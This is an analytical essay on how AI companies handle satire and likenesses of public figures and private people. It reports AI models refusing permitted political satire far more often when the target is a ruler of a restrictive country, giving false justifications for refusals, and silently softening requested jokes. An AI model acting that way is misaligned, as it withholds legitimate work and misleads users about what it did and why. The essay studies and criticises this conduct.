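OpenAI built its DALL-E models to block any image of a public figure. When the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, asked DALL-E for pictures of a series of politicians, it often got pictures of other people. DALL-E drew Joe Biden as a generic tired older man, and Barack and Michelle Obama as white. Sometimes a notice explained that the model could not depict the person, but on other days no notice appeared.

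When GDELT asked for Turkey's President Erdoğan, it instead got "a dignified politician in a formal setting" giving a speech. GDELT wanted plain portraits, but a stand-in is even less useful to a satirist, because a caricature needs a recognisable target. GDELT also worried that viewers who did not know a foreign leader's face would mistake the stand-in for the real person, so a rule meant to prevent misleading pictures could produce them.

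### Jang's argument

OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures when it launched GPT-4o's image tool on 25 March 2025. It gave public figures the same safeguards as people in uploaded photographs, such as bans on erotic and hateful imagery, and let them opt out of being drawn. OpenAI listed satirical and political speech among the uses the change would allow.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the decision that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that OpenAI wanted its policies to apply "fairly and equally to everyone, regardless of their 'status'". She did not want its staff to judge who was "important enough", so anyone the models could depict would be able to opt out of being depicted.

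Jang also thought that AI companies undervalue jokes. She and her colleagues had often asked whether people needed better memes when the same memes could hurt someone. She came to think this was the wrong question, because people shouldn't have to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. Without clear guidelines, the model had also refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. Cartoonists have long exaggerated bodies, so a model that refuses such requests would be bad at drawing caricatures.

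Her point about judging importance is good. American courts still argue over who counts as a public figure, and a company answering millions of requests can't deliberate over each one. But the opt-out doesn't remove the problem, because OpenAI offers its form to "public figures" and someone presumably has to decide who qualifies.

The opt-out list also treats people less equally than it seems to. A president and a pop singer can both block images of themselves, but the public loses a way of criticising the government when the president opts out, and only some jokes when the singer does. If the rule treated them equally, the model would draw both of them or neither. Under OpenAI's rule, the result depends on who has filled in a form, and leaders have staff to do that for them.

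The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested motives Jang didn't mention, including competition from more permissive rivals and political pressure on AI companies to moderate less. Those motives may have played a part, but that wouldn't make her argument wrong.

### Names and photographs

An image model can draw a president from the name alone because it was trained on thousands of captioned photographs of that president, but a user who wants a picture of a neighbor has to upload a photo.

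Blocking names therefore protects the president but not the neighbour. Restricting uploads is almost the neighbour's only protection, but it hardly inconveniences someone who wants to mock the president, because they can type his name.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, barred users from editing "images or videos that depict any real individual" without that person's explicit consent, with no exception for politicians. Under a literal reading, a user could type the president's name and get a caricature, but could not upload his official portrait and ask for the same thing. This restriction suits a private person, such as a neighbour, but makes little sense for a president.

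OpenAI's general terms are looser. *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibits using a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". This combines the consent and deception rules, since consent matters only if people could mistake the result for something real. A cartoon of the neighbour would be allowed unless it amounted to harassment or defamation, which are also forbidden. The policies don't mention satire or parody.

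Software can estimate a person's age from a photograph, but it cannot tell whether the person consented to its use. At the 2025 launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit photorealistic images of children. It enforced this with a classifier that sorted uploads into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and everything else. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97 per cent of the children. About a fifth of the images it flagged as children were something else, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. Children therefore had technical protection, while private adults depended mostly on users keeping their word about consent.

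Newer features make uploads more important. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises that people in reference photos now stay more recognisable. Users can also share the prompt behind a picture for others to run with their own photos, so a teenager could take a prompt written to humiliate a president and try it on a photo of a classmate. Another feature, Sketch, turns a rough drawing into a finished image. A check for photographed faces might miss a recognisable drawing of a neighbour.

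### If a president opts out

OpenAI has a form for public figures who don't want its model to depict them. If the president in the limerick filled it in, the opt-out would cover the cartoon of him asleep in a crib as well as a fake photograph of him asleep at a funeral. OpenAI's published description of the opt-out contains no exception for satire or the public interest, and does not limit an opt-out to one country. A ruler who jails cartoonists at home could therefore also stop a user in Ohio from using the model to draw him. Midjourney's ban on Xi had a similar effect, but here the ruler would make the decision himself.

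In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user tong-118 asked the company to treat traditional fine art of public figures differently from photorealistic pictures of them. A reply signed "Mark G." called the distinction interesting and said he had passed it on as a feature request. This suggests that no such exception existed, though a forum reply is weak evidence of OpenAI's policy.

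The opt-out is still much better than DALL-E's general block, because most leaders will probably never use it. Opting out may also hurt a leader's reputation, since a president who has banned caricatures of himself looks thin-skinned. But that can happen only if people find out, and OpenAI's policy documents don't list who has opted out.

OpenAI could fix most of this by publishing the names of officeholders who opt out and limiting their opt-outs to lifelike images. The opt-outs would then block fakes but still allow cartoons. Singers and actors could keep a broader opt-out, because the right of publicity already protects the commercial value of their faces.

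In August 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people again, but not photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. That kind of rule treats a president and a private person alike and still allows caricature. In March 2025, The Decoder found almost no restrictions on the images that xAI's Grok 3 would make, which suits satirists but leaves private people unprotected. Both companies have released newer image models since.

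One reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. OpenAI's opt-out list does little for the neighbour, because the model doesn't know his face. He can report an abusive picture to OpenAI, and the user who made it may lose access, but by the time he finds out about the picture, his colleagues have probably seen it. Registering his face would protect him better, because the software could then recognise it in other people's uploads, but he would have to trust OpenAI with his face.

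### Sora: permission first, except for the dead

OpenAI tried something like this with Sora 2, a model that generated video with sound, launched on 30 September 2025 together with an app for sharing the results. Users could turn their own face and voice into a "character" and decide who else could use it. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*, users could withdraw permission at any time, delete any video in which their character appeared, and set conditions, such as the character always wearing a fedora. The company also tried to block depictions of public figures who had not joined.

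Six months after it began allowing images of presidents unless they opted out, OpenAI allowed videos of them only with their consent. One reason to be stricter with video is that a moving, talking likeness is easier to mistake for a recording. But few leaders would agree to be mocked, so the rule removed most living politicians as targets.

The system could also have put satirists at risk if a leader had joined. People with a character could see every video that included it, even other users' unfinished drafts, and many Sora videos carried a moving watermark with the creator's name. This access protects private people well, but a president with an insult law could have used it to monitor citizens who were making jokes about him.

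At launch, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* described restrictions on uploading images of photorealistic people. By March 2026, the company let users animate photos of family and friends after confirming that they had those people's consent, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*. A user who wanted to humiliate a neighbour would presumably lie about having consent.

Dead people had no such protection at first. *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (Chopra, Malpas and Blundy, 2025) describes videos of Queen Elizabeth II leaping onto a wrestler and Saddam Hussein strutting into a wrestling ring. MPR News (2025) also mentions videos of the children's television host Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the actor Robin Williams. Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami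 Law Review article, points out that OpenAI strengthened its rules after living celebrities complained but kept allowing videos of dead ones.

In October 2025 OpenAI paused all Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, after some users had made him utter monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025) quotes a joint statement from OpenAI and the estate, which acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. Estates could now ask OpenAI to keep a person's likeness out of Sora. Fortune (2025) noted that it was unclear who would count as a public or historical figure.

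By December, an OpenAI spokesman was saying that the estates' right applied to the "recently deceased". King died in 1968, so his estate seems to have received more protection than that rule offered. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told Chopra and colleagues that OpenAI had mostly stopped the King videos but left many other celebrities unprotected.

OpenAI was right to stop the videos with monkey noises, but it did not need to rely on the family's consent. The videos were racist abuse, and a rule against hateful imagery would have covered them while still allowing respectful history lessons and fair jokes. Giving families control creates a problem with dead rulers. Most people would sympathise with Zelda Williams, but few would want Saddam Hussein's relatives to decide who may mock him. A rule based on public role could separate the two cases, because Saddam's government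 remains open to criticism after his death, while Williams's grief has nothing to do with how anyone used power.

Downloads of the Sora app had fallen 45 per cent by January 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On 24 March, one day after publishing an overview of Sora's safety measures (summarised in Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*), OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for developers' access. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was planning to bring it back.

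### What the filters catch

OpenAI still runs its image models and has published test results for their filters. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, says political deepfakes of real people violate the company's usage policies.

As with GPT-4o's image tool, OpenAI checks both the request and the finished image. A model trained to reason about the company's policies also examines any uploaded pictures.

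To test the checks, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce every kind of forbidden image, from violence to sexual content. An automated grader judged each result ten times, and OpenAI counted how many of the violating images the checks had caught. It ran the test in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before drawing.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
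|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to violate policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violating images caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In both modes, about 99 per cent of all the images were harmless or blocked. The thinking mode produced far fewer violating images to begin with, although it looks worse in the last row. OpenAI attributes the difference to training that teaches the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one instead of carrying it out. The drawback for satire is that a user who asks for a savage cartoon of a president may get a gentle one without being told that the model softened the joke.

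The system card doesn't report how often satire, or any other permissible request, was wrongly blocked. Its overall safety score counts an image as a success if it was harmless or the checks caught it, so a filter that blocked every picture of every politician would score 100 per cent.

The omission matters because OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image tool showed that an extra layer of caution can block many acceptable images while preventing few bad ones. Those tests did measure wrongful refusals, but not separately for satire.

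The September card for Images 2.5 has the same gap, although OpenAI now reports political content separately. With the more precise of the two new models, 90.4 per cent of the political test prompts produced a harmless image, 9.2 per cent produced an unsafe image that the checks blocked, and 0.35 per cent produced an unsafe image that got through. For Images 2.0, 1.06 per cent got through, but the percentages fit a set of only about 280 prompts, so the difference is probably between one image and three.

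OpenAI designed all these prompts to break its rules, so the test can't show how often the checks block jokes that the rules allow. The company could measure that by requesting permitted caricatures, such as the president asleep in his crib, and then the same scenes with an invented politician. If the checks blocked the real president much more often, they would be protecting him from ridicule without protecting the public from deception.

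## Written rules for text: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI can check a picture of a president with filters built to catch political deepfakes, but whether its chatbot will write a limerick about him depends mostly on its training. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document that they use to train their models. Neither document has a section on satire, so a model has to apply rules about abuse, privacy, politics and honesty.

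### When the user asks for an insult

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The version from a year earlier contains a rule that bears directly on mockery. It tells the model to avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly asks for it and no other principle forbids it (OpenAI, 2025).

The exception matters because OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule, such as the ban on hateful content about protected groups. The rule against abuse is only at user level, so an explicit request can override it. The user who wants a limerick about her president and the user who wants one about her neighbour have both made such a request. Under a literal reading of the 2025 text, the model should therefore write both, which is a permissive version of the equal-treatment rule.

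OpenAI's examples are harder to reconcile with that reading. In one, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the model should sympathise instead of making a sarcastic joke about the coworker. In another, the model should agree to roast a short, balding computer science professor who asks for it. The first user didn't ask for a joke and the professor wanted one about himself, so neither example covers a user who wants a joke about somebody else.

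In a third, more relevant example, a user asks for content that makes a competitor look bad, and the model is supposed to offer to write about the strengths of the user's own product. That may be sensible marketing advice, but a model that learned to do the same in politics would respond to a request to mock the president by praising his opponent.

A sample answer in OpenAI's Model Spec also partly reflects the power rule. In it, the model declines a request for racist jokes and offers humour that works "without punching down", meaning without mocking people weaker than oneself. The 2025 text has no rule that the model should compare the joker's power with the target's, but a model trained on this answer might start doing so.

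The literal reading is worst for the classmate. OpenAI tells the model to refuse a user who wants new ways to taunt a boy at school for being gay, because sexual orientation is a protected characteristic. If the user wanted to taunt him about his braces, the ban on hateful content would not apply, and the explicit request would override the rule against abuse. OpenAI surely didn't intend that, and a well-trained model would probably refuse, but it would need a basis other than these two rules.

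### Public figures and private facts

OpenAI distinguishes public figures from other people in its root-level privacy rule. The model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is online somewhere. For public figures, it can give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In OpenAI's example, the model should provide the office phone number of the mayor of Toronto but not the mayor's personal mobile number.

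This is a small version of the public-role rule. It would let a model look up a president's voting record or his habit of dozing in meetings for a satirical poem, but not his medical records. The model could look up very little about the neighbour.

The neighbour has less protection if the user already knows the embarrassing facts. OpenAI makes an exception for transforming material that a user supplies, since she already has it and the model adds little by translating or paraphrasing it. The model should also assume that she has the right to share it. Turning her notes about the neighbour's divorce into verse is close to paraphrasing them. But the argument that rewriting what someone already has does little harm is stronger for an alumni directory than for a poem, because people who would never pass on the notes will pass on a funny poem.

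### Who the joke is meant to persuade

OpenAI's political rules support satire of leaders. The model should be objective by default, but it should help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view. It should argue for almost any position on request, and OpenAI's examples include a critique of OpenAI and a case for Stalin as a good leader. OpenAI also warned that a model that avoids certain topics could, over very many conversations, exclude some opinions from public debate. This is a good argument against refusing jokes about presidents, because a popular model that refuses does so for millions of people, whereas someone turned down by one writer can ask another.

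According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, the new version of the Model Spec keeps objectivity as a strong default and lets users explicitly request a viewpoint, but the model should not choose one by guessing what the user would like. A user who asks the model to mock her president has explicitly requested a viewpoint.

A root-level political restriction in OpenAI's Model Spec bars the model from writing content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. The model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician it concerns. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a letter to his neighbour John that plays on John's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and the model should refuse.

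Under this rule, a limerick about the president written for a general audience is acceptable, but the same limerick rewritten to exploit one person's fear of poverty is not. The distinction is sensible for letters and campaign messages but less clear for comedy. A comedian who performs for students writes jokes that students will find funny, and some of those jokes are meant to change votes. A model that treated every mention of an audience as manipulation would refuse a lot of ordinary political humour.

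OpenAI's fairness rule requires the same standards in similar situations. In its example, a mathematical proof should get the same mark whether Mike or Maria wrote it. A tester could apply the rule to satire by asking a model for the same limerick about presidents from two rival parties. But the rule can't settle the harder question of whether the president and the neighbour are in similar situations.

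### Made-up facts

In an example OpenAI used in its honesty rule, a user writing a satirical news article about the economy asks for invented government statistics. The model should supply them because doing so isn't lying when the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth".

That reasoning is right about the user but overlooks her readers. In OpenAI's sample answer, unemployment falls to 2.3 per cent and inflation drops by half. Both figures are plausible enough that someone who saw a screenshot of the article could believe them. An impossible figure, such as an unemployment rate of minus 12 per cent, would have been funnier and less likely to mislead. The honesty rule does mention misleading third parties, but a model would learn from the example to consider only the user.

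The same gap affects the false claim that $4,000 was stolen from the church roof fund. The user knows she invented the theft, so by the logic of the example the model isn't lying when it puts it into a limerick. The 2025 text has no section on defamation. OpenAI listed spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person among the risks it wanted to reduce, but it treated this as a mistake by the model, not as something a user might ask for.

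The remaining rule is a system-level one to comply with applicable law, which can depend on where the developer and the user are. Under that rule, the model might have to leave the roof-fund line out of either limerick because of libel law. To decide, it would have to know how the law treats presidents and private people, and it would be poor at guessing what a user can prove.

The rule on local law also covers insults to rulers. If the law requires a deployment to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each response what kind of content it removed and why. A user in Bangkok who asked for a written caricature of the king would learn that Thai law was the reason she didn't get it, whereas Midjourney's users found out about the ban on Xi only by typing his name. OpenAI didn't list the target's country as a consideration, so a user in Ohio should be able to mock the Thai king as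 freely as her own president.

### What changed in October 2026

The new Model Spec has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Most requests for satire are situations of this kind.

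In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions philosophically and practically similar, with the same basic order of authority, so the literal reading of the two limericks probably hasn't changed much. But several changes could affect how a model treats the neighbour.

In OpenAI's Model Spec, care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That gives a model reason to think about the neighbor a user wants to mock in a limerick, who isn't in the conversation and will still have to live next door to the user. The root-level rules now also put more emphasis on preventing exposure of private personal information, which should help the neighbor if the limerick is about his divorce.

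The reference to social norms is riskier. In many countries people think it normal to ridicule a president but unkind to circulate verses about a neighbour, so following the norm would lead to something like the public-role rule. But where custom discourages jokes about the king, a model that followed it could protect him even if no law required that. OpenAI's rule on disclosing omissions applies to legal restrictions, but it wouldn't obviously apply to omissions based on custom.

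OpenAI also added advice on requests that people may later regret, using an angry email as its example. The model can point out the likely consequences and help the user think, but it should not act as if she has already made the decision it predicts she will make. This advice suits the neighbour's limerick. If the user says she plans to pin it to his door, the model could mention that he will know who wrote it, then leave the choice to her. The advice would work badly for a poem about a classmate, because the model would be warning the user when the classmate is the one who would suffer.

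Mowshowitz disliked the removal of a section telling the model to "love humanity", which OpenAI counted as style guidance. His more useful criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The two limericks would be a better example than most because they differ only in their target.

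### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules for how to act, and thinks the difference has grown since OpenAI revised its Model Spec.

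None of Anthropic's firm rules covers ordinary mockery, so Claude has to weigh considerations that Anthropic lists, including creative work, privacy, political freedom and the fair treatment of individuals. Anthropic doesn't rank these, but it asks Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, whether the people at risk have consented, and how vulnerable they are.

These factors favour protecting the neighbour. He could lose his job over a believable rumour and, unlike a politician on Justice Powell's account in *Gertz*, he never agreed to public comment. Anthropic also wants Claude to care whether power remains subject to checks such as elections, courts and a free press. From there, Claude could easily conclude that satire of leaders deserves more latitude, although Anthropic doesn't say so itself.

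Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best for all of them. Most people who ask for a rude limerick about a president want to laugh or complain, and the few who hate him can do him little harm with it. People who ask for one about a named neighbour have more varied motives. Many want it for a birthday party or need to let off steam after an argument, but some will post it to the street's group chat. A teasing poem without believable accusations would suit nearly all of them and be of little use to the few who want to start a rumour.

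On politics, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its own opinions. This reticence doesn't rule out writing a limerick that mocks the president, because the user who asks for it is expressing her own opinion. The comparison could still mislead a model into refusing, since civil servants don't usually write political satire as part of their job. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to make the best case for views it doesn't hold.

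### A rule against writing about the famous

Anthropic's system prompts are much blunter. The October 2025 prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 had rules against creative writing about real, named public figures and against persuasive content that attributes invented quotes to them.

The part about quotes is easy to defend, because an invented quote can circulate without the text around it, and people are more likely to share one attributed to a public figure. A fake quote attributed to a neighbour can hurt him too, but few strangers will repeat it.

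The general rule is much harder to defend, because it would protect the president more than the neighbour and would block harmless things, such as a poem congratulating an astronaut. A rule against realistic invented quotes and false accusations, whoever the target is, would prevent most of the damage and still allow the limerick about the president.

Anthropic's constitution contains an argument against rules like this. It warns that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where the rule serves nobody may generalize to a broader view of itself, for example that it cares more about covering itself than about helping people. A system prompt doesn't retrain the model, so the danger is smaller. But a user who sees Claude refuse to write a joke about the president and then write one about her neighbour may conclude the same about Anthropic.

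### From a document to a habit

A model doesn't normally look up these documents while answering, so the developer has to train it beforehand to follow them. There are several ways to do this.

In 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method for training models to follow written policies. The developer gives a model a prompt and the relevant policy, and has it reason about the policy before answering. A second model, also given the policy, grades the responses. The developer then trains the first model on the best responses with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In a further round, the model answers new prompts and the grader rewards answers that comply.

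Claude produces much of the material that Anthropic uses to train models on its constitution. It writes texts that help a model understand the document, conversations where the document is relevant, and responses that fit it. Claude also ranks possible responses.

In both methods a model has to judge whether an answer complies, and a vague rule gives it little guidance. Suppose one answer to the request about the president contains the line about selling his mother, and another gently teases him about his naps. The grader has to decide whether the first is "gratuitous". If the policy doesn't define the word, the grader will probably rely on patterns in its training data, which contain thousands of savage published jokes about American presidents and far fewer, at least in English, about the king of Cambodia. It could easily learn that jokes about the presidents are normal and jokes about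 the king are strange, and pass this on to the model it is training, even though no one at the company chose that result.

OpenAI has similarly defended specific default rules, arguing that a model could in theory work out each answer from general principles, but that doing so for every request is impractical and makes its behaviour less predictable. The October 2026 revision, however, relies somewhat more on values and judgement, so good examples have become more important.

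OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey by asking what is good for society. This is a fair objection to a power rule that has the model estimate everyone's influence. But OpenAI still has to decide about satire, because a grader will reward one of the two limericks.

### Do models follow the documents?

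*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models follow their developers' published guidelines. It divided the guidelines into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and used AI models to judge whether the answers complied. Across 16 models from six developers, it found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent between providers.

The judges included the developers' own models, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules as judged by another of its models. That is a sensible minimum, but a pass proves little about satire. If a company's models all misinterpret "gratuitous" in the same way, the judge will approve the mistake. The 2025 results also predate both the constitution and the new Model Spec.

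OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the same admission in the new version. Someone who gets a refusal therefore can't tell from the document alone whether the model followed its rules.

### The two limericks

The table shows how both documents apply to the limericks and to two variations, one with the roof-fund accusation and one with a private fact. The OpenAI entries follow the 2025 wording and note later changes.

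| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The president would sell his mother for applause | Settled: write it | Left to judgement, with most considerations in favour; the October 2025 system prompt pointed to a refusal |
| The neighbour would sell his mother for applause | Settled by the literal wording: write it; the 2026 emphasis on care supports a word of caution | Left to judgement; the likely readers matter most |
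| The president stole $4,000 from the roof fund | Unclear; depends on libel law | Left to judgement; a believable lie could do real harm |
| The neighbour stole $4,000 from the roof fund | Unclear; depends on libel law, which protects him more | Left to judgement, with most considerations against |
| The neighbour has a secret illness | Settled if the model would have to find out: refuse; unclear if the user supplies the fact | Left to judgement, with privacy and lack of consent against |

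OpenAI gives clearer answers about insults, but its answer about the neighbour is clear mainly because the rule doesn't take him into account. Anthropic gives Claude better reasons to treat the leader and the neighbour differently, but makes it easier for two Claude models to reach different answers. A developer could combine these advantages by adding worked examples to either document. The examples could show the same joke, then the same false accusation, about a president, a neighbour and a classmate, with the preferred answers and the reasons for any difference.

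## The Oversight Board's 2026 test of ten models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents describe how a model should treat a request for mockery, but testing is needed to show how it actually responds. In March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models to criticise leaders and governments around the world. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse if the target's country punishes such criticism.

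The Board found that many models treat one leader differently from another. It did not ask about any private person, so its results cannot show whether a model would treat a president differently from a neighbour.

### How the Board ran the test

The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board asked each model about ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising authority, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each jurisdiction, the Board used four targets: a high office such as "the King", a named leader, an institution such as the House of Lords or China's Communist Party, and the government in general.

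The Board used seven prompts. Two asked for criticism of the target, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes or no on whether the target had done a good job, deserved the user's support, or had given people good reasons to protest. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing it. The Board sent every prompt five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, and got 13,524 usable answers. It lost the rest to technical errors.

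The Board wrote to the models in English from an Australian internet address, through the cloud services that software developers use. It switched off those services' additional safety filters and gave every model a system prompt telling it to follow the user's instructions exactly. People who use a company's own app may therefore meet more refusals than the Board did. For example, the test did not include the October 2025 prompt in which Anthropic told Claude to avoid writing about real public figures.

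To count refusals, reviewers labelled 1,090 answers by hand. The Board used these labels to tune seven automatic classifiers, one for each prompt, then ran them on all the answers. On a separate sample of 390 answers, the classifiers' labels matched those of human reviewers 97 per cent of the time.

A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal, and so did a limerick that mentioned nothing bad about its target. One unflattering detail was enough to pass, so a poem that teased a dictator about his snoring counted the same as one about his prisons. The models may therefore have written milder satire of some rulers without this affecting the refusal rates.

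### Who got mocked

For flyers and limericks together, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the rate for China was 45 per cent.

The Board also ran a regression that allows for some models, places and targets attracting more refusals than others. It gave an odds ratio of 8.63, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.75 to 27.10. The simple odds ratio, calculated from the 14 and 34 per cent figures, is about 3.2. The regression's ratio is larger mainly because it compares requests made to the same model, whereas the simple averages include models that refused nothing, which reduces the difference. The interval is very wide, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size.

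The models refused flyers more often than limericks. The headline figures combine the two, so they overstate how often a model refused to write satire. The Board did not run a separate regression for limericks, and much of the gap may come from the flyers.

On the other prompts, the models refused at similar rates for permissive and restrictive places. They declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time for both, and refused requests involving violence 94 per cent of the time for permissive places and 92 per cent for restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast, the model most willing to write violent satire, was the exception. It refused 61 per cent of the violent requests about permissive places and 89 per cent of those about restrictive ones.

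The averages hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Oversight Board gives in its text:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
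| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The text has no such pair of figures for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, but the overall average implies that the two refused about two-thirds of the requests about restrictive places. Claude Opus 4 was cautious in general, since it also refused more than half of the requests about permissive places.

Among the models that refused anything, GPT-5.2 came closest to the equal-treatment rule, at least in how it treated different leaders. Google's two models make the most informative comparison because the company has the same lawyers and faces the same governments with both. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick, while Gemini 3 Pro refused nearly a third of those about restrictive places. A company policy of deferring to foreign rulers would not easily explain that gap. A difference in training seems more likely.

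### The reasons the models gave

Some refusals cited the laws of the target's country. When asked for a flyer against the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce anything that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws". DeepSeek-V3 declined a flyer about the Saudi government partly because it might break Saudi law.

In other refusals, models cited a general rule about leaders that they did not follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five flyers about Turkey's President Erdoğan, and in one refusal it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about Charles III. When asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it did not make content attacking world leaders, but it wrote every flyer about Trump and Charles.

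The Oversight Board rightly warns that a model's account of why it refused is not reliable evidence of the real cause. This makes the invented rule worse for users, because someone who asks only about Xi will believe that the model treats all leaders alike unless they also ask about Trump. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country concerned. Companies would have to build that notice themselves, because a model writing its own would probably produce more explanations like Claude Sonnet 4's.

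### Does the law explain the gap?

The sample is small, with only five places in each group, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Four of the restrictive places had the highest refusal rates, Taiwan came fifth, and the remaining restrictive place came sixth. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten places count as restrictive, and only two of them would rank that group at least this high. If the grouping had nothing to do with refusals, the chance of such a result would be under 1 per cent.

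That does not show that the laws are the cause, because the Board picked the places deliberately and its two groups differ in other ways. Freedom House, which rates political rights, classes all five restrictive countries as "not free", so a model could have learned to treat them as dangerous subjects without learning anything about their insult laws. The scarcity of published English jokes about some rulers could also play a part.

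Taiwan is the best evidence that refusals depend on more than the law in the target's country. Taiwan has robust protection for speech and does not jail people for mocking President Lai Ching-te, yet the ten models refused 23.5 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about it, compared with about 11 per cent for the other four permissive places. The two Claude models showed the biggest differences. A lot of writing about Taiwan concerns its dispute with China, and models may have learned to refuse more requests on the whole subject.

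The legal explanation also fits Turkey poorly. Turkish courts have convicted far more people of insulting the president than Cambodian courts have of insulting the king. If refusals depended on enforcement, models should refuse satire of Erdoğan far more often. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced all five flyers about Erdoğan and refused all five about Cambodia's King Sihamoni.

A table in which the Board compares Taiwan with the other permissive places appears to have the wrong labels. In it, Gemini 3 Flash refuses a quarter of the requests about Taiwan, although according to the text that model refused none about anywhere. The numbers fit the text if the two Gemini rows trade places with the two DeepSeek rows, and the two GPT rows with each other. The averages across all ten models are the same whichever label goes where, and they reproduce the overall 14 per cent. So the mistake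 matters to anyone comparing individual models on Taiwan, but not to the main finding. (The Board's appendix has similar slips, such as a release date of July 2024 for a version of GPT-5 mini dated August 2025.)

The models are old by the standards of the field. The Board uses "Claude Opus 4", for example, to mean a version from August 2025, and Anthropic was already publishing prompts for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The Board says it did not aim to reach firm conclusions about any particular version. Its table is therefore more useful as evidence that models can differ this much than as a guide to which one a satirist should use today.

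### Were the models protecting users?

The Board believes the refusals export censorship. Its co-chair, Paolo Carozza, spoke of "censorship by proxy that goes across borders" in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026). The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China, but a model will not help with their flyer.

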